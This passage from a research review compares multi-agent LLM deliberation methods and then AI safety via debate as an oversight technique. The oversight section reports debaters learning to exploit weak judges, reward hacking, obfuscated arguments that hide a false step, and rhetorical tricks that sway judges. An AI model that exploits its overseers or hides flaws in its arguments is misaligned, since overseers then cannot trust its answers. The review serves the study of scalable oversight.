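1. A program finds the majority answer and calculates how uncertain the model was about each response, from the probabilities it gave to the words.
2. Another language model reads the responses and names those that disagree most with one another and with the majority.
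3. The program passes on the chosen responses word for word, together with the majority answer and the uncertainty scores.
4. The agents read this material and answer again.

Suppose two agents answer A and one answers B. In an ordinary debate, each agent sees all three answers, including its own, so A appears six times and B three times. With the filter, each agent that answered A sees only its own answer and B, while the agent that answered B still sees all three. A now appears four times and B three times, so B's share rises from 33% to 43%, whether or not B is correct.

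The researchers tested four small models, using four copies of one model in each team. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

| Model | Vote over first answers | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Filtering beat both alternatives for every model, and its margin over the vote was 1.1 to 5.9 points. That comparison gave debate two advantages. The debates generated more answers, and for each debate method the researchers reported the better of two rounds. A user could not tell which round was better without knowing the right answers.

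Some of the gains also came mainly from changes other than preferring disagreement. On arithmetic with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary debate scored 46.3% and the full method 79.7%. When the filter kept similar answers instead, the score was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes, such as showing agents the majority answer or giving them less to read. The preference accounted for a larger share of the gain with the smaller Qwen model, which scored 63.7% with ordinary debate, 74.7% with the full method and 68.0% when the filter kept similar answers.

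The filter was often less selective than its description suggests. With the smaller Qwen model, it kept an average of 3.7 of the four responses on arithmetic. Removing so few responses may be one reason the filter did better than Estornell and Liu's diversity pruning, which lowered accuracy when they used it alone. The filter worked as intended in one recorded debate, where two agents began with 117 as the answer to a sum and one began with the correct 124. The debate ended on 117 without the filter and on 124 with it.

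### Training agents to discuss

Most debate systems use models that were never trained to evaluate a peer's argument. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains a pair of agents for this purpose. An actor answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the actor tries again.

To create training examples, the researchers paused a discussion and generated three possible next responses. One was the agent's natural response, and the other two were prompted, one towards the right answer and one towards a wrong answer. They then continued the discussion from each response several times to estimate how often it led to the right answer. If a steered response changed that rate by more than a set amount compared with the natural response, they trained the agent to prefer the better of the two. They trained the critic first, then trained the actor to work with it.

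Untrained critics tended to endorse wrong answers without useful comment. Trained critics disagreed more readily and gave more detail. To measure how much each agent contributed, the researchers also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks after five rounds.

| Base model | Ordinary debate | Only the critic trained | Only the actor trained | Both trained |
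|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 75.1 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 70.6 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

The results for a trained critic are the most relevant to discussion, because the actor, which gives the answers, had no extra training. Accuracy was one to four points higher than in ordinary debate. There was no control with an untrained actor and an untrained critic, which could have shown how much of this gain came from the two roles alone. Training the actor sometimes also improved its first answer, before it had read any criticism, so not all of the larger gain came from collaboration. Training could also lower accuracy, as it did with Gemma-2 on MMLU, from 57.8% in ordinary debate to 51.0%.

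*Learning from Self-Debate* describes a later method that trains one model to act as every member of a team. The model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem. A program then selects one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and shuffles them so that their order gives no clue. The model reads both and answers again, earning a reward for each correct attempt. When the less common answer is correct, the model can earn the second reward only by giving that answer.

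The table compares this method with reinforcement learning on single answers, using teams of five and one round of discussion. The figures are averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Standard training: vote | Standard training: debate | Self-debate training: vote | Self-debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
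| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Discussion added up to 4.9 points after self-debate training, compared with almost nothing after standard training. Transcripts from the Qwen3-4B teams support the explanation that the agents had become better at judging arguments. Agents switched from wrong to right answers more often on all four sets of problems, and from right to wrong less often on three. Extra training time is probably not the cause, because a self-debate version trained for fewer steps than the standard model still did better in debate.

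Even so, the debates scored lower on average than a vote that took the most common of up to 32 answers sampled from the same trained models. The vote averaged 37.4%, 60.2% and 65.0%. It used far more answers than the debate on three of the four sets. On the other set, where it used only four, the two methods scored within a point of each other. A vote over ten answers would match the number that the debating agents wrote.

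The skill also transferred only partly to other subjects. On four tests of common sense, medicine and human preferences, the version in the table gained 0.2 points from debate. Summaries of news articles overlapped less with reference summaries after each round, with or without self-debate training.

### Remedies in mixed teams

Most of this evidence comes from teams built on one model. Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of varied first answers and of trained confidence only on copies of one model, and Nguyen and colleagues' main results also come from single-model teams. Estornell and colleagues come closer to the proposal by training an actor and a critic, each on its own examples, but both start from the same base model.

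*Learning from Self-Debate* includes mixed teams. A team of three Qwen3-4B agents and two Qwen2.5-3B agents, all with standard training, averaged 52.4% after debate. Every mixed team that included agents with self-debate training did better. The best mixed team scored 56.9%. It combined three Qwen3-4B agents with self-debate training and two without it, so its members differed in training but shared a base model. Five Qwen3-4B agents with self-debate training scored 57.7%, so mixing did not improve on the best single-model team.

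Discussion helped most in a team of three Qwen3-4B and two Qwen2.5-3B agents that had all learned from self-debate. The team scored at least five points higher by debating than by voting. The weaker Qwen2.5 agents may have lowered the voting score, which left more room for debate to improve on it. Both models come from the same developer, so the result is weak evidence about agents with very different training data.

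Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned more wrong majorities than single-model teams, which suggests that these remedies would have more correct dissent to work with in mixed teams. But mixing models could also create new problems. A confidence of 0.8 may mean different things from two models unless both learn to report confidence on the same scale. A filter that favours disagreement may keep passing on a weak model's errors, because a model that is often wrong will often disagree with the majority. A model trained through self-debate has practised only on its own answers, so it may be worse at recognising another model's mistakes.

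## Open-ended tasks: whether discussion widens or narrows the range of solutions

Most of the experiments so far used questions with one right answer, so a team of models lost nothing by agreeing once it had found that answer. A request for a research idea, an essay or a housing policy has many good answers, and accuracy scores don't measure whether a system keeps returning the same one. A few recent studies gave a team the same request many times and measured how much its final answers differed.

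### Counting distinct answers with the Vendi score

Two of these studies use the Vendi score, which estimates an effective number of distinct answers without anyone having to sort the answers into ideas. The experimenter turns *G* answers to one request into embeddings and fills a table *K* with the similarity of every pair. The eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ of *K*/*G* add up to 1 and show how far the answers spread over independent directions. The score is

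exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

This is the formula for the effective number of ideas, with eigenvalues in place of the ideas' shares. For four answers it gives these results:

| Four answers | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

Answers to the same request are always somewhat related, so real scores are far below the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.7, and five answers that similar to one another would score only 2.4. The score also depends on the embedding model. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, one set of answers scored 2.47 with one embedding model and 1.63 with another. A single score is therefore a poor measure of how many ideas a system has, but scores from the same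 test can show which of two systems has more.

### Debate among copies of one model

The same study measured the quality and variety of answers on four open-ended tasks. The tasks were proposing a scientific idea from a keyword, writing an argumentative essay, solving a practical problem with a few household objects, and creative writing. Each run went as follows:

1. Five copies of one model answer the request separately.
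2. Each copy reads the other four answers. The prompt tells it to criticise them, filter out clichés, combine their best elements and write an improved, highly original answer.
3. The copies repeat the exchange once more.
4. The same model, acting as a judge, picks one of the five final answers.

The control without discussion stops after the first step, and the judge picks from the five first answers. The researchers call this voting, although no majority is involved. They ran each method 15 times per request and calculated the Vendi score for groups of five final answers, so scores can range from 1 to 5. A larger model rated quality out of 100, and its ratings agreed with the majority of three human raters in 81% of comparisons.

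When Qwen3-8B produced scientific ideas, their quality was higher after debate (74.0) than with voting (67.2) or a single answer (66.5). Their diversity was lower after debate (2.47) than with voting (2.58). The table gives the results for both of the study's main models.

| Model and task | Quality: voting | Quality: debate | Diversity: voting | Diversity: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, scientific ideas | 67.2 | 74.0 | 2.58 | 2.47 |
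| Qwen3-8B, essays | 74.2 | 80.6 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, practical problems | 66.9 | 76.3 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, creative writing | 76.5 | 80.2 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Gemma-3-12B, scientific ideas | 76.3 | 82.5 | 2.66 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, essays | 82.4 | 84.9 | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B, practical problems | 77.4 | 81.1 | 1.66 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B, creative writing | 80.9 | 84.3 | 2.61 | 2.58 |

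Debate improved quality in every row and reduced diversity in all but one, but the average loss of diversity was only about 3%. Several of the differences are no larger than the variation between groups of runs. With one of the five embedding models tried on scientific ideas, diversity was slightly higher with debate than with voting, at 2.36 against 2.34. Still, the decline is consistent enough to take seriously, and it was larger for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose diversity on scientific ideas fell from 3.13 to 2.72.

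The judge does not explain the loss of diversity, because voting also uses a judge and its answers were about as varied as single answers from the model. Longer debates reduced diversity further. Going from one round to five lowered Qwen's diversity on scientific ideas from 2.54 to 2.38, while quality rose from 69.9 to 78.0. Raising the number of agents from three to seven lowered diversity by a similar amount but added less than a point of quality.

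The prompt may account for some of both effects. Agents that combine the best elements of the same answers will become more alike. Only the debating agents were told to filter out clichés, and a judge of originality would reward them for doing so. The debate also produced 15 answers, while the vote had only five. Letting the judge choose among 15 separate answers would be a fairer test of quality.

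Having a model revise its own answer produced some of debate's gain in quality without its loss of variety. Gemma's scientific ideas scored 81.8 for quality and 2.72 for diversity after solitary revision, compared with 82.5 and 2.44 after debate. But in side-by-side comparisons, the judge chose answers from debate much more often than those from solitary revision.

### Five model families

The "heterogeneous" debate in the study's main experiment uses copies of one model, not different models, and gives them the personas of an economist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a doctor and a historian. These debates began with more varied answers than ordinary debates but lost variety at a similar rate, and their final diversity was mostly close to that of voting.

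In a separate test, the researchers built a team of five models from different families (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3-7B) and tested it on scientific ideas and practical problems. The table compares this team with the two members that the study also tested as single-model teams.

| Team and method | Scientific ideas: quality | Scientific ideas: diversity | Practical problems: quality | Practical problems: diversity |
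|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, voting | 67.2 | 2.58 | 66.9 | 1.52 |
| Gemma-3-12B, voting | 76.3 | 2.66 | 77.4 | 1.66 |
| Five families, voting | 79.2 | 3.41 | 78.8 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, debate | 74.0 | 2.47 | 76.3 | 1.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, debate | 82.5 | 2.44 | 81.1 | 1.60 |
| Five families, debate | 85.6 | 3.29 | 84.1 | 2.63 |

Mixing models increased the variety of answers, while discussion reduced it. Without discussion, the mixed team's diversity was 0.75 higher than Gemma's on scientific ideas and 1.23 higher on practical problems. Discussion reduced the mixed team's diversity by 0.12 and 0.26 respectively, or roughly a sixth and a fifth of those gains, but raised quality by 6.4 and 5.3 points. The mixed team's answers were most varied without discussion, but even after discussion they were more varied than either single model's answers without it.

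This is the most direct published evidence that a team of different models widens the range of answers a user receives. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study does not report results for the other three members alone, and one of them might be more varied than Gemma. The small Llama model from the same study, which wasn't in the team, scored 3.13 on scientific ideas by voting, and the mixed team's advantage over it is only 0.28. On practical problems the Llama model scored only 1.80, so the advantage there remains large. Embeddings may also register differences in style between model families that are unrelated to the solution. As in the other studies of released models, differences in training data are only one possible cause of the gain.

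### Agreement within a run and variety between runs

To explain the loss of variety, the researchers offer a theorem that when the agents within a run become more alike, the final answers of separate runs must also become more alike. They conclude that the system's answers can stay different only if the agents stay different during the debate.

Even when all the agents in a run agree, different runs can produce different answers. For example, if three teams write a metaphor about time in separate runs, every agent in the first team might settle on a river, every agent in the second on a candle, and every agent in the third on a train.

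No assumption in the proof excludes this case. The proof assumes that the runs are independent, that the prompt stays the same, and that random word choice is the only source of differences. Independent runs can still settle on different answers. The proof asserts that agreement among agents within each run leads to agreement across runs, but that step requires a further assumption that discussion pulls separate teams towards the same answer.

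Whether discussion widens or narrows the range of solutions depends on how the agents come to agree. Suppose a model's first answer compares time to a river in 80% of runs and to a candle in the other 20%. The effective number of ideas is then 1.65.

- If each team of five adopts the answer of a member chosen at random, 80% of the final answers are still rivers. The effective number stays at 1.65, even though every team ends in complete agreement.
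- If each team adopts the answer that most of its members gave first, rivers win in 94.2% of runs, and the effective number falls to 1.25.

Discussion therefore threatens variety when every team follows its majority, because the same majority tends to form each time. The transcript studies found that agents often follow the majority, so the theorem's conclusion is plausible as a tendency. The measured losses are consistent with this, but they are much smaller than those in the second case.

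### Keeping agents apart during a debate

The researchers' two remedies, which they combine under the name Creative-MAD, try to stop the agents from becoming alike.

The first remedy gives each agent a "cognitive lens", a way of thinking that its prompt repeats in every round. The five lenses are analytical, emotional, critical, analogical and practical. They describe how an agent should approach a request, whereas the personas describe what it knows. The second remedy limits what each agent reads. After every round, a program compares the agents' answers by their embeddings and shows each agent only the two that are least like its own.

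Together, the remedies raised average diversity by 26% over ordinary debate for Qwen and by 23% for Gemma. Quality stayed about the same on most tasks, though Qwen's fell from 74.0 to 71.5 on scientific ideas. The remedies also reduced the agents' input by about 30%. In a small human evaluation, raters found the new method's answers more varied for 35 of 40 requests and usually called the quality a tie.

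In further tests with Qwen on scientific ideas, agents with lenses scored 2.75 when they read the two answers most like their own, compared with 2.47 in ordinary debate. The score rose to 2.88 when they read two answers at random and to 3.04 when they read the two least similar. About 70% of the improvement over ordinary debate therefore didn't depend on choosing dissimilar answers.

The researchers did not run an important control, in which five agents with lenses answer separately and the judge then chooses. Variety within runs still declined during debates that used the lenses alone, though more slowly than before. The lenses might therefore have produced even more varied answers without discussion. If so, the remedy would only limit a loss that the system could avoid entirely by skipping discussion.

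The remedies also worked for the team of five model families. Diversity rose from 3.29 to 3.91 on scientific ideas and from 2.63 to 3.08 on practical problems, with little change in quality. Better prompts can substitute for different models on some tasks but not on others. On scientific ideas, Gemma on its own scored 3.51 with the remedies, more than the five families scored without them by either voting or debate, but on practical problems it scored only 1.82.

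Some of the added variety was worthless. When asked how to carry an antique lamp too big for a backpack, a Qwen team using the remedies wrote a meditation on the relationship between object and container but never explained how to carry the lamp. Another team, asked for a haiku, wrote a philosophical essay about haiku. An answer that ignores the request usually differs greatly in meaning from the others, so it raises the diversity score.

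### Research proposals from mixed teams

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test of mixing, in which teams wrote more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in machine learning. In most experiments, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with assigned roles discussed a topic over several turns, ending with a single written proposal. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times per topic and calculated the Vendi score over the 50 proposals. When five doctoral students compared sets of proposals without knowing their source, the score matched their judgement of which set was more varied in 87% of cases.

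They then replaced two of the copies with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When all three agents played first-year doctoral students, average diversity rose from 2.75 to 3.40, and it rose on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, however, mixing models lowered diversity by 4% for the same roles and raised it by 34% for teams playing experts from different fields. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude from the smaller test that mixing helps only teams whose roles would otherwise suppress variety.

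The larger test is better evidence against that conclusion. In the smaller one, the researchers ran the mixed teams 25 times per topic, and 25 proposals can contain fewer distinct ideas than the 50 used for the single-model figures. They also compared results on five topics with an average over 20. So mixing probably helped in both kinds of team. But the researchers didn't test teams made up only of GPT-4o or only of Claude, either of which might have matched the mixed team. They also didn't test a mixed team that wrote its proposals without discussion, so the experiment can't show what discussion added or removed.

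Their transcripts show that the first speaker can narrow a discussion before any vote or majority exists. In teams with a leader, the leader divided the subject into parts, and the others mostly stayed within them. Agents opened with phrases of agreement such as "building on" in about 61% of these discussions and with an objection in fewer than 1%. In one case the leader assigned neuroimaging and its limitations, another agent extended the first point to decision-making, and the final title combined the two. Later contributions also stayed closer in meaning to the first speaker's framing than they did in teams of students (average similarity 0.63 against 0.44).

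Having agents write separately before they talk, as the standard debate protocol does, should prevent this, but the results conflict. In one experiment, teams that began by writing separately had the most varied contributions at the start. In a more controlled experiment, teams that wrote separately first ended with less varied proposals than teams that talked from the beginning. Diversity was 2.67 against 3.13 for agents playing senior researchers, and lower on all 20 topics, and 2.20 against 2.24 for agents playing students. These figures don't fit the conclusion that separate writing consistently increases diversity. The cause of the difference is uncertain, because the two formats also differed in that a leader joined the separate writers late in the discussion.

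Findings on team size also conflict. When Chen, Tong and colleagues raised the number of agents from three to seven, diversity rose from 3.09 to 3.32, whereas larger teams in the debates on scientific ideas produced less varied answers. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) also reports that more agents, longer exchanges and more varied personas each made research ideas more diverse. The conflict may be due to how each system produces its final answer. A written synthesis can draw on every agent's contribution, so an extra agent adds material, while a judge that picks one answer discards the rest. Nobody has tested this by changing only the final step.

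### Varied ideas and novel ideas

Answers can vary widely and still be simple. Chen, Tong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate a sample of 60 proposals from each kind of single-model team, on scales from 1 to 10. The diversity scores in this table cover all 20 topics together, so they are higher than those for single topics.

| Roles in the team | Diversity | Novelty | Workability | Overall quality |
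|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 6.48 | 7.95 | 7.88 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 7.08 | 6.43 | 8.03 |
| Researchers of mixed seniority | 6.08 | 7.92 | 6.43 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 6.75 | 7.03 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.02 | 6.42 | 8.50 |

The teams with the most varied proposals had the lowest novelty scores, and those with the least varied had the highest. The students' proposals covered many directions but were fairly modest and easy to carry out. The experts' proposals were more ambitious but resembled one another. In neuroscience, many of the experts' titles combined multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use, while the students' titles ranged from memory replay to alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks.

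The judge rated each proposal separately, so it could give a high novelty score to an idea that the system had produced dozens of times in nearly the same form. The judge was also the model that had written the proposals, and the human raters assessed only diversity, so the novelty scores may partly reflect impressive wording. The ranking of roles is also unstable. In the controlled experiment where all the agents spoke in turn and could read the whole conversation, senior researchers produced more varied proposals than students, at 3.13 against 2.24 on a typical topic.

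These ratings are more relevant than diversity scores to whether solutions are simple, but they don't measure complexity. The study of creative tasks also rated originality and unconventional thinking, but averaged them with feasibility and clarity into one quality score. A debate could raise that score by making answers clearer without making them more original. Neither study counted the steps, parts or constraints in a solution, so there is no direct evidence on whether discussion makes a mixed team's solutions simpler or more complex.

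### Disagreement over policy

In policy discussions, a system may be most useful when it reports disagreement. People who value safety and people who value low costs can reasonably prefer different policies, so a simulation in which they all choose the same one hides the conflict. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested whether using different models reduces this artificial consensus.

Each run had two stages:

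1. Three agents each argued for one of three policies, criticised the other two, and then answered the criticism of their own.
2. Seven evaluators read the whole debate and ranked the policies. Each prompt assigned a value to prioritise, such as security, simplicity, performance or willingness to take risks. The evaluators never saw one another's rankings or reasons.

For each question, 25 runs used Mistral-7B for every role, and another 35 used a different model for each of the seven evaluators, all with seven to nine billion parameters. One question was about protecting children at risk while keeping families together, and the other was about the cost of urban housing.

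Concentration is (*v* − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3), where *v* is the number of first-choice votes, out of seven, that the most popular policy received. It ranges from 14.3% for the most even split possible to 100% for a unanimous vote. The last column of the table shows how many runs the most frequent winner won.

| Question and team | Average concentration | Average votes for the top policy | Runs won by the most frequent winner |
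|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare, one model | 70.9% | 5.6 | 25 of 25 |
| Child welfare, seven models | 46.1% | 4.5 | 32 of 35 |
| Housing, one model | 46.0% | 4.5 | 23 of 25 |
| Housing, seven models | 22.9% | 3.4 | 15 of 35 |

On both questions, the leading policy received about one fewer vote when the models were different. The effect sizes are large, at 0.58 for child welfare and 0.50 for housing. The 0.58 means that when one run of each kind is picked at random, the single-model run is more likely to have the more concentrated votes, by 58 percentage points over the reverse.

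The mixed team's final choices on housing also varied more between runs. Public housing won nearly all runs with a single model, while the mixed team's runs split mainly between rent control and public housing. Excluding ties, the effective number of winning policies rose from 1.2 with a single model to 2.6 with the mixed team. On child welfare, one option offered families far more support than the others, and it won almost every time in both conditions, despite more opposition from the mixed team.

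Mistral-7B was the only model tested alone, and another model might have divided its votes more evenly. Sela also matched each model to an assigned value based on how often it had used words associated with that value in earlier tests. The mixed team may therefore have disagreed more because of this matching, and not only because its models were different. Three of the seven evaluators had the same assigned value, which makes the exact concentration figures hard to interpret for either team.

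Disagreement is also less informative if evaluators ignore their assigned values. Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score how well each evaluator's reasoning followed from its assigned value, then gave better-reasoned rankings more weight. This lowered concentration on child welfare from 46.1% to 40.8% but raised it on housing from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the two evaluators with the best housing scores usually favoured deregulation. Giving more weight to good reasoning can therefore narrow the range of views when the highest-scoring evaluators agree. For pairs of values expected to conflict, both evaluators reasoned from their assigned values in only 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing. The single-model teams were not scored this way, so some of the mixed team's extra disagreement could come from models that followed their roles badly.

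The evaluators in this design do not deliberate with one another. Sela had tried three versions in which they reconsidered their choices, and all of them failed:

- *Reading every other evaluator's criticism.* The models moved to whichever policy nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had supported at first.
- *Reading only criticism from an opposing value.* Even one relevant counter-argument was enough to make a model change sides, and a second round made this worse.
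- *Rereading their own reasoning.* No vote changed in ten runs, because the models simply repeated what they had written.

Sela concludes that models of this size either fully hold their position or fully give it up, and cannot consider an objection and then reject it. The three versions were development trials without the controls of the main experiment, but their results agree with the transcript studies in which agents gave up correct answers after reading their peers. The successful design did not let the evaluators talk to each other, which preserved the variety that came from using different models.

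## Comparison with debate as a method of oversight

The older proposal that shares the name "debate" is meant instead to help people decide which answers to reward when they train future models, which researchers expect to give answers that people can't check for themselves. Two models argue against each other before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. The judge knows less than they do and decides which of them is right. Both methods have models criticise each other's answers, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

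### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the following game:

1. Two debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let a false claim pass.

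The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves many times. After training, the system can return an answer without holding a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, without comparing every destination or knowing at the start that passports matter. If its opponent is likely to expose a poor answer, a debater should also learn to begin with a good one.

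The same approach lets a judge check a calculation that is too long to repeat. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and at least one of those figures has to be false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that range in half, and they repeat the process. After about ten splits they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

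Irving and colleagues prove that if debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A judge who instead checks one written proof can settle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. The researchers offer this as an analogy, since they don't expect real models to play perfectly. In their only experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels that the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, but the debaters exchanged no arguments in words.

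### Opposed incentives in place of different training

| | Deliberation | Oversight debate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To produce a better or more varied answer | To help a weaker judge recognise the true answer |
| Incentives | Agents use each other's answers to improve their own | Each debater tries to defeat the other |
| Who decides | Usually the agents, by majority vote | A judge who takes no side |
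| What counts as success | A right final answer, or a wide range of good ones | A right verdict |
| Need for different training data | It is meant to supply the variety | None in principle, since copies of one model can argue opposite sides |

Deliberation needs agents that already disagree, and training models on different data is one way to get them. In oversight debate, the rules create the disagreement by rewarding each side for winning, so a model can argue against a copy of itself.

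Deliberation is often meant to change participants' minds, but a debater who changes her answer loses. Irving and colleagues say that if Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. Agents in a deliberation would be free to adopt Hawaii, which may be the best destination, but debaters are supposed to have considered it before they answered. They search for good answers during training, and the debate only tests the answers they bring.

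### Judges who can't see the evidence

Most early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Debate between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy did, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with model debaters. Each question had one right and one wrong answer and was about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

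| Help the judge received | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered most of the accuracy lost by not having the story. Selecting more persuasive arguments also made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, possibly because persuasiveness helps a debater more when it is defending the truth, whereas nobody contradicts a persuasive consultant who is wrong. Khan and colleagues used debates between copies of one model, so the improvement did not depend on different training data.

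But a judge who hasn't read a story learns something from any genuine quotation, even without following the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine tasks, and the judge was denied access to an article in only three. On those three, judges did better with debate than alone without the article, but no better than alone with the article. On the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

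Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In another version of the experiment, the models chose which side to defend, and judges believed a consultant equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When the model faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

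### Judges who see the same evidence

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A proposer solves a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, a copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees, and both argue their case. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. In the control, only the proposer argues.

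The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
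| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are within the range of chance, and a simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, the gain came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In those three cases, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two cases, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but the result agrees with the theory of deliberation, in which talk helps agents that can verify what they hear.

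Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A copy of the proposer could find the proposer's mistakes. Single-model deliberation may therefore do poorly partly because the agents' task is to use each other's answers as advice, and not only because their training is identical.

The judge's task becomes harder to study as debaters get stronger, because the gap in ability between them and the judge grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger model. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, but the overseer's chances fell in all four contests as the stronger model improved.

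People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges chose the true one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Consultancy produced no gain, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement looks large because the group started so low. It finished only about nine points above the consultancy group and eight above chance. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

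Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved human judges' verdicts towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

These experiments mostly use models that have not been trained to debate, although debate was originally proposed as a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives its main result in its title. Carro and colleagues describe two further studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues,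 debate training led to less reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on another model's feedback. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers how debate training could support a claim that a system is honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, that argument needs a trustworthy judge and several further assumptions about training.

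### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob could always find a false figure. A dishonest debater can make this much harder by splitting a claim into a hundred steps, chosen so that one is false but nobody can feasibly work out which. Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong and still lose because he can't say where the mistake is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such obfuscated arguments arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

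Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had proposed a protocol in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation. It avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the complete argument, which gives up the advantage of examining only one disputed step. Prover-estimator debate keeps that advantage but changes Bob's task:

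1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is.
3. Alice picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
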